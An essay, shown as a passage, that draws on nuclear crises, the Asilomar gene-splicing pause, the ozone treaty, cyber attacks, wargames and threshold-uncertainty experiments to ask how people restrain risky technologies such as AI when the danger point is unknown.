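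During the Cuban crisis, for example, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the alarm was wrongly wired, and it sent nuclear-armed fighters towards the runway. Their pilots thought that war had begun, and an officer drove out flashing his lights to stop them. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland while watching the early-warning radar at Thule so that commanders could tell an attack on the radar from a broken telephone line. If the bomber had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, it would have looked very much like an attack.

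*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), written for Chatham House, a London research institute, lists thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when people came close to using nuclear weapons. If each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in an explosion, the chance of getting through them all was 88 per cent. It was about half at 5 per cent each, and a quarter at 10 per cent. These probabilities are not from the report, and its cases differ a great deal. They include Kargil and the stand-off of 2001–02, in which Perkovich finds no credible nuclear threat. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist who reviewed a longer list in 2017, argued that hardly any of the episodes had been close, because people noticed the errors and the safeguards worked.

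Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House writers, takes the opposite view in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017). He argues that scholars and officials become overconfident because they assume that a crisis which ended well was under control. He attributes an outcome to luck when nobody's control explains it, or when it was good even though control had failed. By that definition, Petrov's decision was partly luck, because no Soviet rule would have led another officer on duty to make the same decision. Tertrais's reply is somewhat persuasive for the 1979 case, where the procedure was to check other sensors and it worked, but much less so for the Wisconsin case, where safety depended on a man reaching the runway in time.

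### What eighty-one years can prove

The world went eighty-one years without a nuclear war between August 1945 and 2026, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the chance of war is the same every year, the chance of avoiding war for the whole period is the yearly chance of avoiding it raised to the 81st power. The last column of the table shows how likely each of the three levels of risk is given this record, starting from the assumption that all three were equally likely.

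| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Belief in this level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 92 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 44 per cent | 31 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 8 per cent | 6 per cent |

The record counts against a steady risk of 3 per cent a year, but it hardly distinguishes 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent. Over the next eighty-one years, the chance of a nuclear war would be 8 per cent at the lower rate and 56 per cent at the higher.

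If a nuclear war would have killed most of the people who might later study the risk, most of those who do study it will look back on a peaceful record, whatever the risk was. How much to discount the record for this is a disputed question in probability, but the discount is probably modest because many people would survive all but the worst nuclear wars.

The risk has also varied from year to year, and a few very bad weeks, like those of October 1962, could account for most of the total. If so, the average matters less than how leaders and their warning systems behave in those weeks, and the long quiet periods provide little evidence about that.

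### Taboo or fear of retaliation

Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders held back partly because using nuclear weapons came to seem illegitimate. Her best evidence comes from wars with little threat of retaliation. The United States lost some 58,000 people in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and it did not use them against Iraq in 1991. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons.

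Nuclear weapons' limited military usefulness explains some of this restraint. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1966 that small nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam, because the enemy offered few good targets, and that American bases would be very vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer in 1991, recalled in his memoirs being unnerved by how many nuclear weapons his staff calculated it would take to damage one Iraqi division in the desert. The taboo may also have helped to keep such studies short and secret.

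Surveys can separate these reasons by changing one detail at a time. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino told Americans that Al Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the president could destroy with conventional or nuclear missiles, killing the same number of civilians either way. When both kinds had a 90 per cent chance of success, 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70 per cent, and to 51 per cent when it fell to 45 per cent. These shifts suggest that many respondents did not regard nuclear use as forbidden.

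*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) posed a harsher choice. In its scenario, Iran attacks an American warship and the war that follows stalls. The president can keep fighting on the ground and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Nearly 60 per cent of respondents approved of the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about as many approved when it would kill two million.

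Later surveys have qualified these findings. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020 and found that people were less willing to bomb the city if they first thought about whether the law allowed it. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells found in 2021 that Americans who read more about what a nuclear strike does to its victims were less supportive of one. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about an imagined war with NATO and found them much more averse to a nuclear strike than to a conventional one. Surveys by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found no firm taboo against using nuclear weapons in Britain, France or Israel.

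The result on vivid detail gives the crystal ball argument some support, because respondents were safe whatever they answered and still became less willing to use nuclear weapons when they saw the consequences more clearly. But most of these surveys cover nuclear attacks that nobody can retaliate against, and the respondents are citizens, who don't give the order. Reid Pauly studied the records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials playing them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, apparently more so than the public. The officials both feared retaliation and disliked the weapons, and it is hard to tell from the records how much each motive mattered. Still, the public's willingness to approve of bombing a defenceless country is a reason to doubt that the taboo alone would hold if second-strike capability disappeared.

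### Russian threats since 2022

Two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin said that Russia was "one of the world's leading nuclear powers", and the hints continued. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* mentions claims of a heightened alert, threats to resume testing, the movement of small nuclear weapons to Belarus and a new doctrine with a lower threshold for use. The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats by December 2024.

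Perkovich thinks only one of them was serious. He sorts nuclear talk into allusions, which remind people that the weapons exist, and expressed threats, which tie their use to a demand. He sorts actions into gestures, which the other side is supposed to notice, and real preparations, which a government would probably try to hide. France made a gesture in March 2022 when it quietly sent two extra missile submarines to sea. A threat is grave if the leader makes it personally, attaches a clear demand, is losing something the country's doctrine treats as vital, and has little time left.

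In late September 2022 most of this was true of Russia. Its troops were retreating, and Putin promised to use "all weapon systems available to us" to defend Russian territory. American intelligence, which had intercepted military communications, told President Biden there was up to a 50 per cent chance of a nuclear strike if the Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt. If the chance of such a collapse was one in five, the overall risk was up to 10 per cent, which is frightening but well below the odds people attribute to Kennedy.

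The collapse did not happen, and in late October Putin denied making any nuclear threat. Biden's officials had avoided hinting at nuclear use, even with the usual phrase about keeping every option open, and had tried to use the taboo to restrain Russia by warning of isolation and other penalties. In November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared the threat or use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Nobody outside the Kremlin knows whether the taboo, fear of an American response or the steadier front line mattered most.

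A commentator in Real Clear Defense (2026) calls the Russian threats a bluff that still slowed Western aid. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, also thinks they limited American help under Biden, and that they had lost their force by late October 2025. The critics may be right about most of the 135. But they judge the autumn of 2022 by its outcome, which cannot show that Putin was bluffing then, because the circumstances in which American intelligence expected a strike never arose.

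Western governments acted as the crystal ball argument predicts. They could see where a direct war with Russia might lead, so they stayed out of the fighting and released some weapons slowly. The Ukrainian government could see the danger too, and its country would have been the first victim, yet it kept fighting and struck back at Russian forces, including in Crimea. Sood attributes this to resolve, because Ukraine believed its existence was already at stake. The prospect of a nuclear strike restrains a government less when it thinks holding back would also destroy the country.

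## 1974 to 2023: restraint over gene splicing, ozone and cyber attacks

Everyone involved in the nuclear crises knew roughly what the weapons do, but people have also given up advantages to avoid harms that might not have existed. Biologists paused part of their own research in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of some very useful chemicals, before anyone had proved that either was dangerous. The effects of attacks on computer networks are uncertain too, but governments have done much less to limit those attacks.

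### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species. They usually put the joined pieces, known as recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies them as it multiplies. Some strains live in the human gut.

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to add bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object that the virus's genes might end up in bacteria that grow inside people. Pollack later described the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition", as quoted in Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. He later wrote that he had chosen to wait until he could be sure the risk was nonexistent.

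Some evidence about SV40 was reassuring. Manufacturers had grown polio vaccine in monkey cells, and several million people had received doses contaminated with the virus. At a meeting in January 1973, scientists found no sign that this had changed cancer rates, though they lacked a full study.

The technique improved quickly. By that summer Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two Californian scientists, had joined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and inserted them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June, the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

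In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and so might spread cancer. The eleven signers admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile research. They included Boyer and Cohen, who were among the leaders in the field and had a lot to lose by waiting.

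According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium, but this can only be true of work that other scientists would have heard about. In the same years the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons organisation that later used gene splicing.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume gene-splicing experiments. They argued for more than three days. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause without categorical restrictions. The British biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone in the room believed the work carried no hazard at all. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how an injured laboratory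 worker might sue, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their research. Fredrickson, who soon afterwards became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach an agreement by themselves.

The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over", provided that researchers took precautions. Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, including Watson and Joshua Lederberg. Lederberg had feared that the rules would become law, and Cohen refused to support wording he had not seen. None of the three was asking for a longer pause.

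The pause had lasted about seven months, but the rules that replaced it lasted much longer. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed four levels of precaution, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms with airlocks and showers. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous germs. The NIH issued detailed rules in July 1976. For some work, the rules allowed no more than about one bacterium in 100 million to be able to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money.

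The rules stayed roughly as strict until the end of 1978. They mostly caused delay and expense, because laboratories with the highest level of protection were scarce. But the scientists also started a public quarrel that lasted about five years, with town meetings, proposed laws and attempts to stop the research through the courts. When an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he had done the right thing, he said it had been right at the time. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he added that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again.

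Most biologists now think the feared risks were overestimated. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, report millions of experiments over twenty years with no documented harm to public health. They accept that the people who had seen no danger were right, although both had helped to organise the Asilomar meeting. They still defend the precautions because Congress passed no restrictive law and the NIH was willing to relax the rules as the evidence came in. By 1995 most of the experiments needed no special permission, and high school students were doing some of them.

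Fredrickson argues that this record should play no part in judging the decision of 1975, since nobody had it then. That is fair, but he also points out that some of the experiments the scientists had forbidden were the only ones that could have shown whether they were dangerous. The Asilomar rules partly solved this problem by letting safer experiments go ahead and using what people learned from them, whereas a complete ban would have delayed that learning.

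Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing to the secrecy that Szilárd and other physicists asked of their colleagues in 1939. But the physicists feared a German bomb, while the biologists were competing for discoveries and prizes. A biologist who broke the pause would have faced the disapproval of the people who judged his grants and papers. The moratorium is evidence of restraint in building a technology, and nuclear history offers little such evidence. However, it was brief and narrow, and no government thought its security depended on the result.

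### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and widely useful, including in refrigerators, spray cans and foam and for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet radiation, so losing it would cause more skin cancer.

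The theory was plausible, but estimates of the damage kept changing. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected continued emissions to eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone, but by 1984 it expected 2 to 4 per cent. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when other propellants were cheap and many shoppers had already changed brands. It did little about other uses, and in March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts.

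Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others blamed the solar cycle or changes in air circulation.

On 16 September 1987 twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. That month an American team was flying instruments into it from southern Chile, and at the end of September the team announced that ozone was disappearing where chlorine compounds were abundant. A panel of scientists confirmed the link to CFCs in March 1988. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote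 that the negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning because nobody could yet explain it. He may be right about the documents, but it's hard to believe the hole made no difference to how seriously politicians and the public took the talks.

So the governments acted on a good theory and incomplete evidence. They did not know how much ozone the world would lose, or whether the loss would suddenly speed up past some threshold, as it had over Antarctica. In laboratory experiments, uncertainty about such a threshold tends to destroy cooperation. Cooperation probably survived here because the cuts cost so little compared with the possible damage.

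The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that international cuts in CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting alone would still have gained it about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the theory had only a 2 per cent chance of being right, so the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Countries with less to gain might still have preferred to leave the cuts to others, so the negotiators banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

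The cuts are usually said to have been cheap because there were substitutes, but in 1987 nobody had good ones ready for refrigerators and electronics. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for them around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it seemed likely. The industry thought it could have them within about five years if there was a market. Governments were relying on the prospect of substitutes, and the threat of a treaty helped to produce them. DuPont also had less at stake than its size suggests, because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Days after scientists confirmed the link between CFCs and ozone loss, it announced that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production.

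### Cyber attacks

Nye compared cyber attacks with nuclear weapons in 2011, mainly to ask what governments could learn from the slow development of nuclear strategy, though he thought the two technologies were vastly different. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and even the smallest crosses an obvious line. Someone who breaks into a power company's computers can leave harmful code there for years before using it, and the victim may never find out who did it. An attacker can also do damage gradually, stealing files one year and disabling machines the next, so neither side may ever clearly decide to go to war.

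The worst cases also differ. Nye quotes the analyst Martin Libicki, who thought that losing computer networks could take a country back to the economy of the 1990s, while a nuclear war could take it back to the Stone Age.

Nye also warned that people who plan for a new weapon have little evidence to work with. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian at the Pentagon in the 1960s, told an officer in an argument over war plans, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Strategists relied on elaborate calculations instead, and the government spent a great deal of money based on the results. Nye thought cyber strategists had more evidence, because hackers, criminals and spies attack networks all the time and people can study which defences work. But nobody had seen a full cyber war between states, and nobody could tell from the smaller attacks how one would spread.

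Governments have shown little restraint in using cyber weapons on a small scale. By 2011 someone had sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges with a program called Stuxnet, and hackers had attacked Georgian networks while Russian troops were invading the country. Nye pointed out that China had few reasons to limit its computer espionage because it gained far more than it lost. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya against Ukraine. The program spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the American government's estimate. None of these attacks killed large numbers of people or led to a wider war.

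### A wargame about confidence

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study whether cyber attacks would make nuclear war more likely. They ran it between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players in 115 teams. The players included officers, diplomats, students and technology workers, and 71 per cent were American.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented country with nuclear weapons. A neighbour of equal strength stirred up a revolt in a border region and sent in security forces. In the second round the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The teams chose from sixteen actions, including diplomacy, air attack and nuclear attack, and wrote down their reasons.

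The researchers varied only what the teams knew about the computers and communications that control nuclear weapons. Some teams had an exploit, a secret way to break into the enemy's system and stop it launching. Some learned that the enemy had one against them. Others were in both situations, or neither. The two exploits were described almost identically, with a high chance of success and an unknown duration.

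Scholars had predicted that leaders who feared losing control of their weapons might use them early, or that the same fear might make them cautious. They had also predicted that the danger might come from leaders who were too sure of their own cyber exploits.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first round. The second round, after the invasion, went as follows.

| What the team knew | Teams | Share that used nuclear weapons |
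|---|---|---|
| It had an exploit and its own system was secure | 24 | 21 per cent |
| It had an exploit and its own system was vulnerable | 26 | 11 per cent |
| It had no exploit and its own system was vulnerable | 23 | None |
| It had no exploit and its own system was secure | 24 | None |

These percentages amount to about eight teams, all of which had an exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the fifty teams that had one is about 0.4 per cent, so the exploit very probably mattered. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is a difference of only two teams, which could easily be luck.

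Teams with an exploit usually wanted to use it. In the second round, 82 per cent of those with secure systems did so, as did 92 per cent of those with vulnerable ones. Of the forty-three teams that planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces, thirty-nine included the computer attack. Many combined it with air strikes or other conventional attacks, reasoning that they should act while the enemy couldn't launch.

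The players could still see what a nuclear war would do, but the exploit weakened deterrence because some of them believed it would let them fight one without being hit. Schneider and colleagues call this overconfidence. Some of the confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had told the teams that the exploit would probably work. Stronger evidence of overconfidence is that about 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Some teams with a vulnerability also planned to repair it, although their instructions said it was unclear how. So players tended to believe in their own attack and play down the enemy's.

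Fear of the enemy's exploit did not lead to early nuclear use. In the first round, about 60 per cent of the players whose team had only a vulnerability said it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and in the second round 48 per cent did. These are self-reports, and the teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability also never used nuclear weapons, so the vulnerability may not have caused the restraint. It also led some teams to give junior commanders permission to launch, or to plan to let machines do so, in case the enemy cut off their orders. Either step would make an accidental war more likely.

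The game had only one move per round and no live opponent, so nobody faced retaliation. The researchers also made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether even an extreme case would matter. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what governments would do, but the direction of the effect is more believable because the teams differed only in what the researchers had told them.

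### Conditions that went with restraint

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases somewhat similar to AI in which private groups limited a risky technology with little help from government. Restraint was more likely when the risk was salient, the field was small, the government seemed ready to step in, and journals and respected scientists supported it. Asilomar met all of these conditions. Governments negotiated the ozone treaty, but some of the same conditions applied.

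| | Gene splicing | CFCs | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to hold back | A small field, mostly with public grants | A few large producers and their governments | Many states, and criminals too |
| Cost of holding back | Months of delay, then extra safety work | Small, once substitutes arrived | Losing intelligence and a possible military advantage |
| Shared experts | The researchers themselves | Atmospheric scientists who pooled their data | Experts who often work in secret for rival states |
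| Could they change course later? | Yes, at the next review | Yes, the treaty allowed for revision | Partly, but an unused exploit may stop working |

An exploit can stop working as soon as the enemy updates its software, so a government that waits to use it may lose it and gain nothing, whereas a biologist who waited seven months could still do the gene-splicing experiment.

Three cases can't show which condition matters most, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Asilomar because the scientists stopped, and many other researchers must have had similar doubts, carried on and never written about it. The nuclear record suggests that having few actors and a shared body of experts is not enough. The negotiations of 1946 had both, but they failed because Washington and Moscow each feared it would be unsafe without the bomb. What the actors stood to lose by holding back, especially when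 a rival might not, seems to have mattered more.

Like Kennedy and Khrushchev, the biologists and the ozone negotiators did not know how likely the disaster was, but they could describe how it would happen. A bacterium carrying a tumour virus's genes might spread from a laboratory worker's gut, and thinning ozone would let in radiation that causes cancer. So people can act on a clear picture of harm even when they know little about its probability. But the biologists and the negotiators gave up little, and the biologists could recover what they had given up within months, whereas a government that lets a rival take the lead in a military technology may never catch up.

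## 2012 to 2026: experiments and models of cooperation when the danger point is unknown

The gene-splicing pause, the ozone treaty and the nuclear crises differed in so many ways that we can't tell from history what effect uncertainty had by itself. In a laboratory, researchers can change what people know about a disaster and keep everything else the same. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg did this with a game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players, so the game could represent any group that must make sacrifices to avoid a danger.

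### The first experiment

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Each player could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. A group could buy only 100 chips at the 10-cent price, so avoiding the loss meant buying at least 50 at €1 each.

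Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone could see these proposals and pledges, but they were not binding. All ten players then bought their chips simultaneously, in a single round.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions, with ten groups in each. The loss was either exactly €15 or anything from €10 to €20, and the target was either exactly 150 chips or anything from 100 to 200. Where a value was uncertain, a computerised wheel picked it after the players had bought their chips.

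| What the players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| The target and the loss | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The target but not the loss | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The loss but not the target | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the target made it collapse. Sixteen of the twenty groups with an uncertain target bought so few chips that they had no chance of reaching it. The other four had a 7 to 20 per cent chance, and all of them missed it. Two groups with a known target also failed, and in each of them a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

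Uncertainty about the target also changed what players proposed and whether they kept their pledges. When players knew the target, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they knew the loss but not the target, they proposed higher targets, 166 chips on average, but 82 per cent bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to get other people to contribute. More than half described themselves as averse to risk, but those players bought no more chips than the others.

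### Why the target matters more than the loss

A simplified version of the game shows the reason. Suppose every chip costs €1, the group needs 100, and each of the ten players is due to buy 10. A player who buys none saves €10 and gives up 50 cents of the small payments, so he gains €9.50, but the group then misses its target and he loses €15. As long as the others buy their share, he does better by buying his, which makes this a coordination game. In the real game the temptation to buy none was weaker, because a fair share of 15 chips cost only €6 and returned 75 cents to the buyer.

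Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, and the group has already bought enough to be inside that range. One more chip raises the chance of reaching the target by 1/*W*, so it is worth 15/*W* euros to its buyer, plus the 5 cents. If the range is 100 chips wide, the chip is worth 20 cents and costs €1, so the player would rather leave it to someone else. If the range is 15 chips wide, the chip is worth €1.05, so the player gains by buying it.

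At a width of 100, the same chip is worth 20 cents to each of ten people, or €2 to the group, twice its cost. Each player would have gone home with €30 if all ten had bought every chip they could, and with €16 if nobody had bought any. So the uncertain target put them in a prisoner's dilemma, although they feared the loss just as much as before.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than the €5.25 a player could gain by buying nothing. Waltz's argument about warheads works in the same way.

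However, these players always lost money when they missed the target. If they had thought there was only a one in four chance that missing it would do any harm, the expected loss would have been €3.75, and withholding would have been more profitable. Much of the argument about AI is over whether the worst disasters can happen at all, so the encouraging result about uncertain losses applies to less of that argument than it seems to.

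### How narrow the range has to be

In theory, cooperation should fail once the range of possible targets is wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by keeping the expected target at 150 and changing the width of the range.

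| Possible targets | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None | 18 per cent |

At a width of 10, the six groups that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. At a width of 20, no group escaped. The figures for the first and last rows match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and add no new evidence. Each row has only ten groups, but cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, which makes the result more persuasive than the group count alone would.

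The limit also depends on the size of the loss. If missing the target cost each player €150, a group could in theory cooperate with a range 158 chips wide. This helps explain why leaders in nuclear crises could be careful without knowing which step would start a war. They expected to lose almost everything if they were wrong, and they usually lost little by not firing. Experimenters can't expose students to losses that large, so they test losses only a few times the cost of avoiding them.

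Doubt about whether a danger exists and doubt about where it begins make each other worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two governments both think a step of restraint means giving up 1 unit of benefit and that the danger point lies somewhere in a range 100 steps wide. One is sure that the danger exists and that the disaster would mean a loss of 300 units. Each step of restraint lowers its expected loss by about 3, so it holds back. The other also puts the loss at 300 but thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the danger exists. Its expected loss is 15 and each step lowers that by about 0.15, so it goes ahead, even though both governments may have read the same reports.

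### When nobody knows the odds

The wheel gave every possible target the same chance, and the players knew it. The odds of real dangers are seldom known. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when players don't know the odds either. The paper is an early version of the study whose account of ambiguity opened this subject.

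Three hundred Magdeburg students played in groups of six. Each began with €40 and chose in each of ten rounds whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account ended below the target, they lost 90 per cent of whatever they had left. Some groups knew that the target was €120. Others knew only that it was between €0 and €240, and a player drew a ball at the end to determine it.

Some groups with an uncertain target saw how many balls there were of each kind, so they knew the odds. For other groups, the researchers hid the odds, even from themselves. In one version, they sent a student to another room to spread fifty balls across a sheet of paper in any way the student liked, without saying what it was for.

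All ten groups that knew the target reached it, seven of them with exactly €120. Four of the twenty groups that knew the odds contributed €120 or more, compared with one of the twenty that did not know the odds. This is some evidence that ambiguity does extra harm, but most of the damage came from not knowing the target. In a shared-resource experiment described in *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups that knew only that a danger point existed cooperated about as well as groups that knew its range.

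Groups in every version of the game proposed targets close to €120, so they began with similar intentions. But when the players did not know the odds, they started a little more cautiously and then adjusted their contributions to what the others had given. One group put in €6 in the first round and only €26 in the whole game, while another put in €14 in the first round and €118 in total. Nearly a third of all players said afterwards that they had cut their contributions after seeing others give little, and only 6 per cent said they had given more after seeing others give a lot.

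When people can't see the danger clearly, they watch each other instead. A government unsure of the risks of AI might do the same, and a rival's first visible move could influence it more than any scientific report.

### Warnings in the middle of the game

An uncertain danger point still raises contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared their game with one that had no target, in which chips only brought the small payments. Groups bought 49 chips on average with no target, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. Theory had predicted that selfish players would buy nothing when the target was uncertain or absent. The extra 28 chips were worth €1.40 to each player. But 77 chips fell well short of 100, the lowest the target could be, so the increase did not make the disaster noticeably less likely.

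Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, accept that an uncertain threshold is better than none. They test whether a warning partway through the game can restore cooperation that uncertainty has reduced. They had 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia play the ten-round game, again in groups of six with $40 per person. Some groups knew the target was $120, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to either $84–156 or $108–132.

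The wide warning did not help. Groups that received it had a 38 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that got no warning. The narrow warning immediately made players contribute more, and by the end those groups had put in $124 on average, slightly more than groups that had known the target from the start. Groups with the narrow warning had a 61 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 90 per cent for those that had known the target. With ten groups in each version, the gain from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance.

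The narrowly warned groups could have made themselves safe by contributing $132, or $22 each. Only two of the ten did. Most aimed for about $120, which left them an even chance of disaster. A player would take home $11 on average at $120 and a certain $18 at $132. The extra $2 per person was well worth paying for the group, but barely worth paying for any one player acting alone. The groups contributed almost exactly what individual self-interest would predict.

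In a 2026 follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 adults online, with an average age of about forty, and put them in groups of five with 40 tokens per person. This time the warning also raised the range in which the target could lie. Some groups first believed that the target was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

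| Information about the target | Groups that contributed at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 from the start | 64 per cent |
| 100 to 200 from the start | 28 per cent |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 28 per cent |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 36 per cent |

The warned groups gave much more in the second half, and nearly all of them passed 100 tokens, the danger point they had originally expected. Most still fell short of the new one, partly because the warning left them little room to catch up. A group that had given 60 tokens by then needed 90 more, out of a maximum of 100 in the remaining rounds. A warning about a fast-moving technology might have the same problem, since the evidence gets clearer as the time left to act runs out.

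The first row of the table matters most for the crystal ball argument. These players knew exactly where the danger was and how much they would lose if they didn't avoid it, yet more than a third of the groups failed. Reaching the target of 150 tokens took three-quarters of what they had. When the known target was 100 tokens, or half of what they had, every group reached it. Knowing where the danger lies may therefore be enough only when avoiding it requires giving up relatively little.

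Hurlstone and colleagues also found that the pledges and proposals players made before the first round poorly predicted how much a group would eventually give, while those made halfway through predicted it much better. The researchers suggest that governments should renew their promises whenever the evidence changes.

### Races

In all of these games the players all make sacrifices, and nobody gains by getting ahead. Rival governments developing a powerful technology, by contrast, hope to get ahead, and they may know little about each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of this situation.

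In this model, two states race to build a military technology. Each decides how much of its research capability to put into safety, which slows it down. A state with a capability of 1.0 that puts 0.4 into safety races at a speed of 0.6. The faster state is more likely to finish first, and a quantity called decisiveness sets how much more likely. The winner then uses the technology. A winner that put 0.4 into safety has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that hits both states equally.

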